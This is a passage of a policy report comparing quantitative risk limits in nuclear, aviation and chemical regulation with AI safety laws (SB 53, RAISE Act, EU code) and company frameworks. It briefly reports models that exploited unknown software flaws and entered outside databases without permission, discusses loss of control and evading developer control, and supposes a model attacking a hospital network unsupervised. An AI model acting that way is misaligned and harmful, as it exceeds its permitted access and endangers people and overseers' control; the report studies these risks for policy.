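The plant in this example also meets HSE's separate criterion for large accidents. HSE proposed that an accident killing 50 or more people at a single site should count as intolerable if it was likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years. It based this national criterion on one case, Canvey Island in the Thames estuary, where people lived beside refineries and gas stores. HSE had studied the risks there in 1978 and 1981, and took the level that remained after improvements as what society had been prepared to tolerate.

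Operators of the most dangerous sites do the analysis themselves and have to send HSE a safety report showing that they have taken all necessary measures, but HSE can stop a site from operating if the measures are seriously deficient. Both the duty in the Act and HSE's 2001 criteria still apply.

### The Netherlands: rarer by the square

The Dutch government set its risk limits in the 1980s, when it had to decide how close to homes it could allow chemical plants and filling stations selling liquefied petroleum gas. It started with children aged 10 to 14, who were the least likely to die of other causes, with a risk of about one in 10,000 a year. It decided that a hazardous site should add no more than 1 per cent to that risk, or one in a million a year.

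For accidents that kill many people at once, the government drew a line. The tolerated yearly frequency *F* of an accident killing *N* or more people was

*F* = 1 / (1,000 × *N*²)

The line allows an accident killing 10 people once in 100,000 years, one killing 100 once in 10 million years, and one killing 1,000 once in a billion years. Because the allowed frequency falls with the square of the number of deaths, the line allows far fewer expected deaths from big accidents than from small ones. Accidents killing 1,000 people may cause an average of one death every million years, compared with one every 10,000 years for accidents killing 10.

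The case for the square is that a disaster does more damage than the same number of separate deaths, since it can destroy a whole community and overwhelm its hospitals. The case against is that each victim loses as much either way, and that money spent preventing very rare disasters could save more people elsewhere. In 1980, the NRC's advisory committee had suggested a compromise that raised the number of early deaths to the power of 1.2, so that an accident killing 1,000 people counted as about 4,000 deaths. Under the Dutch square, the same accident counts as a million deaths. The NRC's final goals contain no such adjustment.

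The Dutch line for group risk began as a limit and later became a guide value, which a local authority could exceed if it explained why. Under a new planning law, in force since January 2024, national rules no longer prescribe the line, and municipalities only have to take group risk into account in areas that a fire, explosion or toxic cloud could reach. The limit of one in a million for individuals is still binding.

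| Regulator and risk | Limit | Where the number came from | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NRC: early death of a reactor's neighbour | 5 in 10 million a year | 0.1 per cent of other accidental deaths | policy; optional under Part 53 |
| FAA: each catastrophic failure | 1 in a billion flight hours | accident record, shared among 100 assumed failures | guidance, reissued in 2024 |
| HSE: death of a member of the public | 1 in 10,000 a year | a tenth of the limit for workers | guidance |
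| HSE: accident killing 50 or more | 1 in 5,000 a year | Canvey Island | guidance |
| Netherlands: death of a site's neighbour | 1 in a million a year | 1 per cent of children's risk of death | binding |
| Netherlands: accident killing 1,000 or more | 1 in a billion a year | frequency falls with the square of deaths | no longer prescribed |

For accidents that kill 50 people, the Dutch line is one accident in 2.5 million years and HSE's criterion is one in 5,000 years. The two aren't quite equivalent, because the British figure is the limit of what is tolerable and the Dutch one was a value to aim for. But two neighbouring countries with similar chemical plants and much the same evidence still chose figures 500 times apart.

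The gap between the British and Dutch limits grows with the size of the disaster. HSE set a limit for only one size of accident, but analysts often extend it to others by halving the allowed frequency each time the number of deaths doubles. For an accident killing 2,000 people, the lowest reading of OpenAI's "thousands", this method allows one accident in 200,000 years, while the Dutch formula allows one in 4 billion. An AI company that promised to follow the practice of other industries would still have to specify which country's limits it would use.

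### How do regulators know what the public will tolerate?

Regulators mostly infer how much risk people accept. Chauncey Starr, an American engineer, proposed a way to do this in "Social Benefit versus Technological Risk", published in *Science* in 1969. He assumed that societies find a rough balance between risks and benefits by trial and error, so that accident statistics show what people accept. For activities such as flying, driving, hunting and using electricity, he compared deaths per hour of exposure with the benefit, which he estimated from what people spent on the activity or earned from it.

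Starr concluded that people accept risks about 1,000 times greater when they choose them, as skiers do, than when someone else imposes them. He also found that the accepted risk rose with roughly the cube of the benefit. If that were right, people would accept about eight times the risk for an activity twice as valuable.

The method treats whatever risks people have put up with as acceptable to them. But a family living beside a refinery may not know the risk or may be unable to afford to move. Past behaviour may also be a poor guide to what people want now, after they have become richer or learned more about a danger. The results also depend heavily on assumptions about how to measure benefits and how to group activities. Other researchers who changed these assumptions got quite different relationships from Starr's data.

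For "How Safe Is Safe Enough?" (1978), Baruch Fischhoff and four colleagues asked 76 people to rate the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies, including nuclear power, handguns, vaccinations and bicycles, and to say how much safer each would have to be before the risk was acceptable. They considered the current risk too high for most of the 30, which contradicts Starr's assumption that society had already found the right balance. They were willing to accept more risk for larger benefits, as Starr had thought. They wanted stricter standards for risks that people hadn't chosen, but also for risks that were unfamiliar, that people couldn't control, or that could kill many at once.

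The participants were members of the League of Women Voters in Eugene, Oregon, and their spouses, so they were not a representative sample of Americans. Answers to such questions can also change with the wording. Nobody in the study had to pay for the extra safety they asked for, and someone who wants nuclear power to be ten times safer might change their mind if it raised their electricity bill.

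Regulators have mostly followed Starr in treating a risk that people already live with as evidence of what they will tolerate. The NRC did this by making a comparison with other accidents, although nobody chose an accidental death rate of 5 in 10,000, and HSE did it by using Canvey Island. In 1981 Starr proposed limits for reactors, with an upper bound of one death per 10,000 people a year, which he equated with the normally accepted risks of routine living. The NRC's figure for early deaths is 200 times lower than that upper bound.

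Public comment is supposed to correct for bad inferences, but the people who comment aren't representative of the public. One individual and one company together sent at least 66 of the 152 submissions on the NRC's Part 53 rules. Consultation did make the NRC answer objections in writing. The 1978 findings would apply to almost any survey about AI, because an AI catastrophe would be unfamiliar, outside the victims' control and possibly enormous. People asked about it would probably want a much stricter limit than one based on car accidents.

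### Industry does the sums

In all these industries, the company that wants approval produces most of the evidence. It knows the equipment best, and the regulator could rarely afford to repeat the work. But companies' studies can give very different results for similar equipment. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, compared the owners' risk studies for pairs of similar reactors. Sequoyah and Watts Bar, in Tennessee, had the same design and the same owner, but analysts first calculated that Watts Bar was about 13 times more likely to have an accident. After redoing some of the work, they calculated that it was only twice as likely. The group also found that a backup shutdown system in reactors designed by General Electric had been much less reliable in use than calculated.

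A wrong estimate in a risk study may not matter much if the NRC also weighs other considerations. In aviation, more can depend on the manufacturer's judgement, because the FAA lets some Boeing employees approve parts of a design on its behalf. Congress allows this, and the FAA has long relied on it because the agency lacks staff.

The Boeing 737 MAX had new software, MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down without pilot input. Boeing's engineers assumed that if the software did this by mistake, pilots would recognise and correct the problem within seconds. They therefore rated such a failure in normal flight as major rather than catastrophic. The FAA tolerated major failures 10,000 times as often as catastrophic ones, and its rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe did not apply to them. Boeing let the software rely on one sensor at a time. It later gave MCAS much more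 power over the aircraft without making sure that the FAA's specialists understood the change.

A faulty sensor reading set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018, and the crash killed 189 people. FAA analysts estimated that without a fix there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency sent pilots instructions and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. In March 2019 the same fault brought down an Ethiopian Airlines flight, killing another 157 people.

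The limit of one in a billion stayed the same throughout, but it didn't help because the manufacturer had classified the failure as one to which the limit did not apply. In 2020, Congress tightened the FAA's supervision of manufacturers but did not end the delegation of such decisions to them. An AI company makes a similar classification when it decides that its model falls below a capability threshold, though no agency has delegated that job to it.

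Under Part 53, applicants can propose their own limits, so the NRC now relies on them for part of the threshold as well as the analysis. This looks a little like an AI company's safety framework, except that the NRC can reject the limits an applicant proposes.

### Does the comparison hold for AI?

The Frontier Model Forum points out that AI has a much shorter record of failures to learn from than aviation. The contrast with nuclear power is weaker, because only one serious accident had happened at an American commercial plant when the NRC adopted its goals. Analysts estimated the likelihood of a meltdown by combining records of how often pumps, valves and generators failed.

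Like engineers in other industries, AI developers can measure some parts of a risk, such as how often a safeguard fails and how much a model helps a novice with a laboratory task. But they have no similar statistics on how terrorists behave. They also cannot safely multiply the failure rates of separate safeguards, as aircraft engineers do with separate computers, because an attacker looks for one method that defeats every safeguard. An attacker who finds such a method can also share it with everyone else who uses the model.

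#### No fence around the site

A limit on individual risk works for reactors and chemical plants because only the few people nearby face a risk close to the limit. If 1,000 people live within a mile of a reactor and each has a yearly risk of 5 in 10 million, the expected number of early deaths is one every 2,000 years. A pandemic that started with an AI model's help could reach all 8 billion people on earth. At the same individual risk, the expected number of deaths would be 4,000 a year.

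An AI regulator that copied the NRC's best-known figure would therefore permit something the NRC would never have contemplated. A limit on the frequency of large accidents, like HSE's or the Dutch line, suits AI better. The regulator would then have to decide how much extra weight to give a disaster because of its size, a question on which Britain and the Netherlands reached very different answers. It would also have to choose a unit for the limit. Aviation's limit is per flight hour, so the number of accidents allowed grows with traffic. A limit for each AI model would likewise let the total grow with the number of models, unless someone capped the total and divided it among them.

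#### Deliberate harm

The nuclear industry has a precedent for dealing with misuse, though not in the safety goals. The NRC defines a "design basis threat", which describes the saboteurs that a plant's guards must be able to defeat, including their weapons, training and help from insiders. This approach doesn't require anyone to estimate how often such people will attack. The regulations contain the general description, but the details are secret.

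Some AI companies define a threshold by describing an attacker, such as a novice with a science degree or a team with millions of dollars. Nuclear regulators also fell back on describing the attacker when they couldn't put a probability on deliberate attacks, which counts in the companies' favour. But the commissioners, not the reactor's owner, chose which attacker to plan for.

#### Who loses the plant?

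When Starr proposed his limits for reactors in 1981, he argued that owners would often want more safety than the public demanded, because a meltdown destroys an expensive plant. He thought the NRC needed to add requirements mainly for equipment that protects the public but not the plant, such as the containment building, and otherwise check that owners were acting sensibly.

An AI developer's position is closer to that exception than to the rule. If a customer uses its model to make a pathogen, the developer may face lawsuits and lose customers, but it still has the model. Much of its spending on safeguards protects strangers rather than its own property. By Starr's reasoning, regulators have the most to do in such cases.

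#### What an AI regulator could borrow

The British duty would transfer to AI more easily than any of the numbers. A developer would have to adopt a safeguard unless it could show that the cost was grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. Rough estimates would often be enough, as in the example of the chemical plant. A competitor's use of the same safeguard would be good evidence that it was practicable, but a competitor's failure to use it would not be an excuse for leaving it out. The duty would still need an upper limit on risk, because otherwise a developer that had done everything practicable could release a model no matter how dangerous it still was.

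Regulators could also adapt aviation's ban on catastrophic single failures by requiring that no single jailbreak, stolen password or faulty monitor be enough to let a model cause severe harm. Testers could look for violations without estimating how likely anyone was to exploit them. They would have to be independent of the developer, because otherwise the rule would depend on the developer's own classification of how severe a failure would be, as it did when Boeing's MCAS was approved.

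The NRC's trial period might work for AI, but its six-year timetable would not, since AI companies may release several generations of models in that time. The NRC published provisional numbers in 1983, kept them out of licensing, and tested them on decisions it had already made. A government could do the same with the releases of Claude Opus 4 and Astra. It would set a trial limit, ask the companies and its own intelligence agencies to estimate the risk that each release added, and publish whether the limit would have changed the decision to release each model.

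## Thresholds in AI law and what they leave to companies

No AI law passed so far in California, New York or the European Union sets a maximum probability for a disaster, as the rules for reactors and aircraft do. California and New York have defined in numbers how much harm counts as catastrophic. The EU has no such number, but developers that follow its code of practice have to explain why they consider their risks acceptable. In all three places, the developer chooses the capability threshold and is the first to judge whether its own models have reached it. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes signs of a consensus on regulating frontier AI through safety frameworks that companies write and publish.

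### California: more than 50 people or $1 billion

California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect the following January. In the text of the law, State of California's *California SB 53* (2025), a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to one of two outcomes. One is death or serious injury for more than 50 people, and the other is more than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property. The harm must also arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

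- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision";
- evades the control of its developer or user.

Property can be intangible, but a fall in a company's share price doesn't count. The definition also leaves out risks from information that people could find in much the same form elsewhere, unless the other source is an AI model of this general kind. A developer therefore can't excuse its model's advice on nerve agents by pointing out that a rival's model gives the same advice.

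Legislators lowered the casualty threshold while they were working on the bill. It was more than 100 people in mid-2025, according to an analysis for the California Assembly, and is 50 in the law. The damage threshold was $1 billion in both. None of the law's 16 opening findings about AI and its risks explains why these numbers were chosen. The legislature had a better claim than a company to choose them, but it gave no more reason for its choice than the companies gave for theirs.

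### What California asks developers to write

The law applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers that, together with their affiliates, have more than $500 million in annual revenue are "large frontier developers" and have the most duties. They must publish a safety framework, comply with it, and review it at least once a year.

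The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten subjects, including "defining and assessing thresholds" for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The statute doesn't specify where those thresholds should be or what must happen when a model crosses one. The California Assembly said in an analysis of 11 September 2025 that the bill prescribes no particular standards and requires developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks.

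Suppose one company sets its biological threshold at a model that helps a science graduate make a known pathogen, and another sets it at a model that makes one without human help. The second company would add safeguards only once its models were far more capable. Both could comply with SB 53 if they published their thresholds and kept to them.

The phrase "foreseeable and material" doesn't settle how much risk a developer may take. A lawyer could argue that a one-in-1,000 yearly chance of killing 50 people is material, or that the chance must be at least one in 100. The law also doesn't forbid a developer from releasing a model that poses a material risk, though it requires the developer to publish a summary of its risk assessment by the time it deploys the model.

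California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a failure by a large developer to follow its own framework. This makes the framework's promises enforceable, which is an improvement on the voluntary Seoul commitments. It also makes precise promises riskier to publish. A company that promised to withhold any model whose safeguards failed more than once in 1,000 attempts could break the law by releasing one that failed twice. It would be much harder to show that a company had broken a promise to use "appropriate" safeguards.

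A large developer can also change its threshold without anyone's approval, but it must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions that determine which companies the law covers (frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer). The law doesn't require a regular review of its definition of catastrophic risk, which sets how much harm counts as catastrophic.

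### New York: the same numbers, with a regulator attached

New York's RAISE Act originally went further. The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in damage. A court or regulator applying that rule would eventually have had to decide which risks were unreasonable.

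The state replaced that text before it took effect. *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a client note by the law firm Morrison Foerster, says the changes bring the Act closer to California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to AlgeriaTech's *What the RAISE Act Does*, and the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amending bill, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), uses California's definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word, including the three kinds of conduct. It also leaves capability thresholds to the developer and drops the ban on unreasonable risk.

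New York's law adds some provisions that California's lacks. Developers must describe "in detail" how they handle each subject in their frameworks. They have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. The maximum penalty rises to $3 million for violations after the first.

The state is also creating an office within its Department of Financial Services to run the system, funded by the large developers. The office can make rules to implement the Act and consider requiring further reports or publications. In its annual reports, due from 2028, it can recommend changes to any part of the Act, including the figure of 50 people. These powers do not clearly let the office set a capability threshold itself, but it could press developers for more precise ones. A developer also needs the office's agreement on the schedule for reporting risks from its internal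 use of models. In California, the developer can choose any reasonable schedule and notify the state.

### Europe: no number, but a duty to justify

The definition of "systemic risk" in Article 3(65) of the EU's AI Act covers negative effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole "that can be propagated at scale", according to an excerpt quoted by Emergo by UL, a consultancy for makers of medical devices. This is broader than California's definition, since a model could damage fundamental rights without killing anyone or destroying property, but it doesn't specify how many people must be harmed. xAI's current framework lists almost the same effects and also gives no figure for deaths.

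The Act applies these rules to general-purpose models with high-impact capabilities. It presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure. The model's developer must assess and reduce systemic risks. Following a voluntary code of practice, published on 10 July 2025, is one way for developers to show that they have done so.

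Under Commitment 4 of the code, reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, signatories set their own criteria for acceptable risk, determine whether a model meets them, and decide on that basis whether to go ahead. Under Measure 4.1, they are to justify the criteria, define measurable tiers by what a model can do, and include a safety margin for errors in the assessment. The code also lists four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattack; loss of control; and harmful manipulation.

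*Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) requires a company to give an argument for its threshold. It also says that signatories will often have to use methods that are at least state of the art, unless a less advanced one can conclusively rule out the risk. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged that the code's safety chapter went far beyond industry practice at the time. That is a fair judgement of the process. The code asks for far more analysis than SB 53 does, but a company that did all of it would still choose for itself the level of risk it called acceptable.

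Under the EU's AI Act, the developer proposes a risk threshold and the European Commission can reject it, as in the NRC's alternative rules for new reactors. This makes the EU's system stronger than either state's. The Commission can evaluate a model, demand safeguards if it has serious concerns, and require the developer to restrict or withdraw the model. It can also fine a developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

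The table applies the six decisions from the start of this report to the three laws.

| Decision | California and New York | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Which harms count | legislature: death, serious injury and property damage from three kinds of conduct | Act: a broad list of effects; code: four named risks |
| How large a harm | legislature: more than 50 people or $1 billion | no figure |
| How likely it may be | "foreseeable and material", with no limit | developer, who must justify the choice |
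| Which capability signals danger | developer | developer, using measurable tiers |
| Who rules on a model | developer | developer; the Commission can evaluate it |
| Which safeguards suffice | developer | developer; the Commission can demand more |

### Two sets of documents

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework is the safety framework that California law requires. For Europe, OpenAI describes it as the public summary of a separate Safety and Security Framework, so it may not contain all of the company's justification for its criteria.

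The document shows the code's influence, covering its four named risks and describing three tiers of capability for each except manipulation. It describes no dangerous level for manipulation because OpenAI considers the area exploratory and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. The lowest tiers are informative because the Preparedness Framework no longer describes any level below "High". In biology, for example, a model in the lowest tier gives novices little advantage over a search engine but may lower some barriers for experts.

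OpenAI also says it records why it considers a model's risks acceptable, along with foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning might no longer hold. A regulator could use such a record to ask whether those conditions had arisen.

Anthropic keeps its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy separate from its compliance documents, so it can focus the policy on the risks it considers most important without redefining "catastrophic" each time a legislature sets a new figure.

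Keeping two sets of documents makes it less clear which promises a state can enforce. Suppose OpenAI released a model without the safeguards that its Preparedness Framework requires. California can penalize a large developer that fails to follow "its own frontier AI framework", but OpenAI could reply that the framework the law refers to is its separate legal document, which it had followed.

The attorney general would have some good arguments that SB 53 applies to the Preparedness Framework too. The law defines a framework as documented protocols for managing, assessing and mitigating catastrophic risks, and the Preparedness Framework fits that description. OpenAI also writes that the two documents "together describe OpenAI's practices". In addition, the law bans materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, wherever they appear, unless they were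 reasonable and made in good faith. A court might accept any of these arguments, but a company could remove the doubt by declaring that both documents count.

### One attack under five definitions

Suppose the criminals in the earlier example use a model to shut down a hospital network, 300 patients die, and property damage comes to $5 billion. Both figures are well above California's thresholds, but whether the attack fits the state's definition depends on how much the criminals did themselves.

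If the attackers gave the model a general instruction and left it to find the weaknesses and break in, the definition covers the cyberattack, because the model carried it out without meaningful human oversight. If they directed every step, the definition probably doesn't cover it, because the model didn't help with one of the listed weapons, act unsupervised or escape anyone's control. Many real attacks would fall between these cases, with a person approving some steps and ignoring others.

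| Definition | Criminals direct every step | The model attacks unsupervised |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | probably outside | inside |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | probably outside | inside |
| EU AI Act | probably inside, though it has no figure | probably inside, though it has no figure |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | inside | inside |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | outside | outside |

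OpenAI's legal document covers both versions of the attack because its thresholds of 50 fatalities and $1 billion aren't limited to California's three kinds of conduct, and its cyber category includes helping human attackers. OpenAI is therefore stricter than the statute here. Under the Preparedness Framework, the attack's 300 deaths are too few, and its $5 billion in damage is well below the $200 billion minimum. The attack would meet that definition only if it also gravely injured about 1,700 people, on the lowest reading of "thousands" as 2,000.

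The difference also matters after the attack. SB 53 requires developers to report harm from a catastrophic risk, and any death resulting from loss of control of a model or theft of its weights. If the criminals directed every step of the attack through an ordinary account, none of these would clearly apply, and the developer might have no duty under SB 53 to tell the state about an attack that killed 300 people. In the EU, a single death can be a serious incident that the developer has to report.

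The result also depends on the weapon. If the criminals had killed the same 300 people with a nerve agent and the model had given them expert-level help, California's definition would cover the attack even if they had supervised the model closely. It would probably not cover a truck bombing that they planned with the model's help.

Even when an incident meets the definition, SB 53 doesn't make the developer pay for the deaths. The state can penalize the developer for hiding the incident, misleading the public or breaking its own framework. The maximum penalty for one violation is $1 million, or one five-thousandth of the damage in this example. Victims might be able to sue under other laws, which SB 53 leaves in place.

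### A year of SB 53

In November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, published *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a guide to putting laws like SB 53 into practice. The guide defends leaving so much to companies. Legislators may lock in rules that don't work if they act too early, but waiting may leave society exposed. SB 53 is meant to produce the evidence for better laws later. Companies have most of the technical expertise, so they design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies check their claims.

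The guide describes risks that have become real since the law passed, including models that exploited unknown software flaws and got into outside databases without permission. It calls SB 53 a critical first step but says it should not be "the final chapter". According to the guide, California will need better evaluation and assessment, enough information about serious incidents, and a response to AI that fully automates AI research. The guide also treats some basic questions as open, such as which companies the law should cover and how detailed their frameworks should be.

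(Several contributors have since changed jobs. One member of the writing group now works at Anthropic and one adviser at OpenAI, while another writer has joined the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives the companies' reports.)

The law's weak point is verification. ARI, an advocacy group, objected in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law gives the state no systematic way to find out whether companies comply, so officials would have to rely on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The statute largely supports this objection. The emergency services office receives incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use, but the law doesn't give it the power to test a model or inspect a company's records.

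The mid-2025 version of the bill included audits of whether companies followed their own safety protocols. These would have started in 2030, to allow time to train enough auditors. The final law only requires a company to describe its approach to using third parties.

The whistleblower rules help fill the gap. If employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents reasonably believe that the developer they work for has broken the law or created a specific and substantial danger, it may not punish them for telling the attorney general. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel.

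The reports on incidents and internal risks under SB 53 are exempt from California's public records law, and the state will publish only anonymized, aggregated information about incidents, starting in 2027. If SB 53 is meant to gather evidence for a future risk threshold, much of that evidence will be available only to the companies and the state.

### Washington: orders, an accord and three bills

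The federal government has shown that it can overrule a company without publishing a threshold. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. In October, *Lawfare*, a publication on law and national security, described the resulting system in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*.

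The order took the choice away from the company far more decisively than SB 53 could, but the government published no threshold for how much risk was acceptable. Other developers therefore couldn't tell which capabilities would bring a similar order, and the public couldn't tell whether officials were stricter than Anthropic or worried about something else.

On 29 September President Trump took a much lighter approach. He and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports creates no new regulatory requirements. It asks each company for four layers of control:

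1. internal controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave, during training and deployment;
2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator who also checks them;
4. an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

Trump called the accord "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) described it as formalizing industry self-regulation. Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only "a start". The accord refers to possible future laws or regulations but doesn't commit anyone to them.

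The companies have since agreed to deadlines. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a report that they would hire outside auditors by the end of December. Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026) reports that control standards and board reviews will follow in January. So the auditors will start before the companies have settled the standards for the controls being audited. According to ITHome, a Chinese technology site, the parties have also not fully defined which "key areas" the controls must monitor.

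Some members of Congress want binding rules. A June draft called the Great American AI Act would have blocked state laws on AI model development for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced the first version of the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. It was also meant to avoid differing state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

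*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious proposals that existed by December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Who would test models | What else it would do |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised by Lori Trahan | independent verification organizations | set no binding federal safety standards |
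| MONITOR Act, from Adam Schiff | independent verification organizations | require approval before a developer releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | government evaluators inside the companies | require models to meet government safety standards |

All three proposals would move the final ruling on a dangerous model from the company to the government. They differ more on who sets the standard for that ruling. Under FRONTIER, a company could still write much of the standard itself, because there would be no binding federal one. MONITOR would make approval a condition of release, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does. The SAFE AI Act would also have the government write the safety standards, so officials would take over most of the last three of the six decisions.

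Under the SAFE AI Act, CAISI, the federal centre that evaluates AI models, could also require companies to "specify ... and adhere to bounds" on how fast capabilities grow or on the resources that go into development. It could require a set level of human oversight too, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. If a company specified its own bounds, their strictness would depend largely on whether CAISI could reject them as too loose.

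The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. In the hospital example, this might cover a model that attacked the network on its own while doing another task for its user, but not one that attacked it at the criminals' request. Liability can work without an agreed threshold, because a court considers harm that has already happened. It is less useful against a disaster so large that the developer couldn't pay for the damage.

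The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three with a Republican backer, Celeste Maloy. The Commerce Secretary's emergency powers to halt a model would begin almost at once, but most of the other measures would take effect after 18 months. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, the government's safety standards might not apply until the middle of 2028. Until then, officials could halt a model without a statutory standard for when to do so, much as they did in June.

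### Westminster: the first of ten gaps

Britain has no frontier AI law. Its AI Security Institute tests models with the companies' cooperation but can't compel them to provide access or to act on what it finds. In November 2023 the British government wrote that organisations were best placed to decide which safety practices applied to them. Three years later, a cross-party House of Commons committee disagreed about the most important choices.

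The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, identifies ten gaps in the country's arrangements for AI safety. The first is "missing definitions of acceptable harms and risk thresholds". According to the report, decisions about which risks society should accept, and which safeguards it needs, "must ultimately rest with Government", accountable to Parliament and informed by researchers. As described above, none of the American laws or proposals gives a public body such broad responsibility for deciding which risks are acceptable.

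The committee also points out that nothing guarantees action when the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. Several other gaps it identifies relate to this, including the lack of powers to access models, verify companies' claims and halt a deployment. A government that defined acceptable risk without these powers would have to trust each company to judge whether it had stayed within the limit.

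The committee suggests, among other measures, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm. Like the duty on British employers to do what is reasonably practicable, it could apply at once. A regulator could then add upper limits on risk as the evidence improved.

A select committee can only make recommendations, and a British threshold would have limited reach. The committee notes that most leading models come from companies in the United States and China, outside British jurisdiction. It has therefore asked for evidence on a global convention on AI safety, which Britain could pursue during its G20 presidency in 2027.

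## Whether the deference constrains anything

The Commons committee wants government to decide which risks society should accept, and several AI companies say much the same. Agreeing requires little of them while no government has made the decision. The companies still choose the thresholds and release the models, so their statements matter only if they change what the companies do.

### The case against the companies

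OpenAI counts a disaster as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people. Suppose someone objects that this threshold is much too high. A company that says society should settle such matters can reply that its figure is provisional, whereas it would have to defend the figure if it claimed the right to set it. No public body has taken up the question, so the objector has nobody to argue with, and the company's staff keep using the figure.

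On this view, the company keeps all the authority it says others should have. It writes the definition, runs the tests, judges the results and can change the rules afterwards, while saying that others should decide makes its choices harder to challenge.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, supply some of the best evidence for this criticism. They scored twelve companies' frameworks for SaferAI, and several of their 65 criteria concern how a company decides what risk to tolerate. Nearly every company scored zero for seeking outside guidance or public input on its tolerance. Google DeepMind earned 10 per cent because it draws on research and industry forums. (SaferAI had helped to write one of the twelve frameworks, that of the Emirati company G42, which came third overall.)

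A company that thinks the public should set the thresholds could at least have asked some members of the public where to set them. The scores cover only what the companies published, so some may have consulted people without saying so, but consultation that outsiders can't see does little to make a decision legitimate.

In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a panel of seven outside experts gave Anthropic's framework a B-, OpenAI's a C+, Google DeepMind's a C and Meta's a C-. The index describes the frameworks as having "weak teeth". OpenAI's leaders can override their own advisory group, nobody outside Google DeepMind can tell which body could halt a release against the executives' wishes, and Meta's framework gives its board no power over deployment. All four companies had weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause on their own. Axios' *AI companies retreat from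 safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a durable replacement.

The institute was also unimpressed when Anthropic, OpenAI and the chief executive of Google DeepMind endorsed the option of a pause in the first half of 2026. Each wanted a pause only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time on terms that others could verify. None specified what would trigger the pause, what would end it or who would judge. Because no such agreement exists, deferring to one leaves a company free to continue. However, OpenAI and Anthropic have both since paused some of their work without waiting for anyone else.

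Collman, Rogero and Brewer go further in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, which reviews five early frameworks, the latest from March 2025. They wrote it for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for its warnings about superintelligence. They argue that the companies have a motive for leaving out how much risk they accept, because an honest estimate would look so bad that investors would hesitate and policymakers would ask whether such companies should exist.

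Collman and colleagues find much of their evidence in small omissions. Google DeepMind described safeguards for models "reaching" a dangerous level, and Collman and colleagues insert "assessed as" before "reaching". The addition matters because tests can miss an ability, so the models a company has assessed as dangerous may be only some of the dangerous ones.

They want companies to estimate the chance of failing to anticipate a dangerous ability, of failing to detect it, and of failing to guard against it. If each chance were one in ten and the three were independent, at least one failure would occur about 27 per cent of the time, although each stage would look fairly reliable by itself. A framework that covers only the dangers its writers have thought of makes no allowance for failing to anticipate one.

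The argument about motive is harder to assess. A company that didn't know how to estimate the risk might publish the same framework as one that was hiding a bad estimate. Anthropic's Risk Reports, which began in 2026, also partly do what Collman and colleagues asked for, since they assess overall risk and weigh it against benefits, but they still don't specify how much risk would be too much.

### The case for a provisional line

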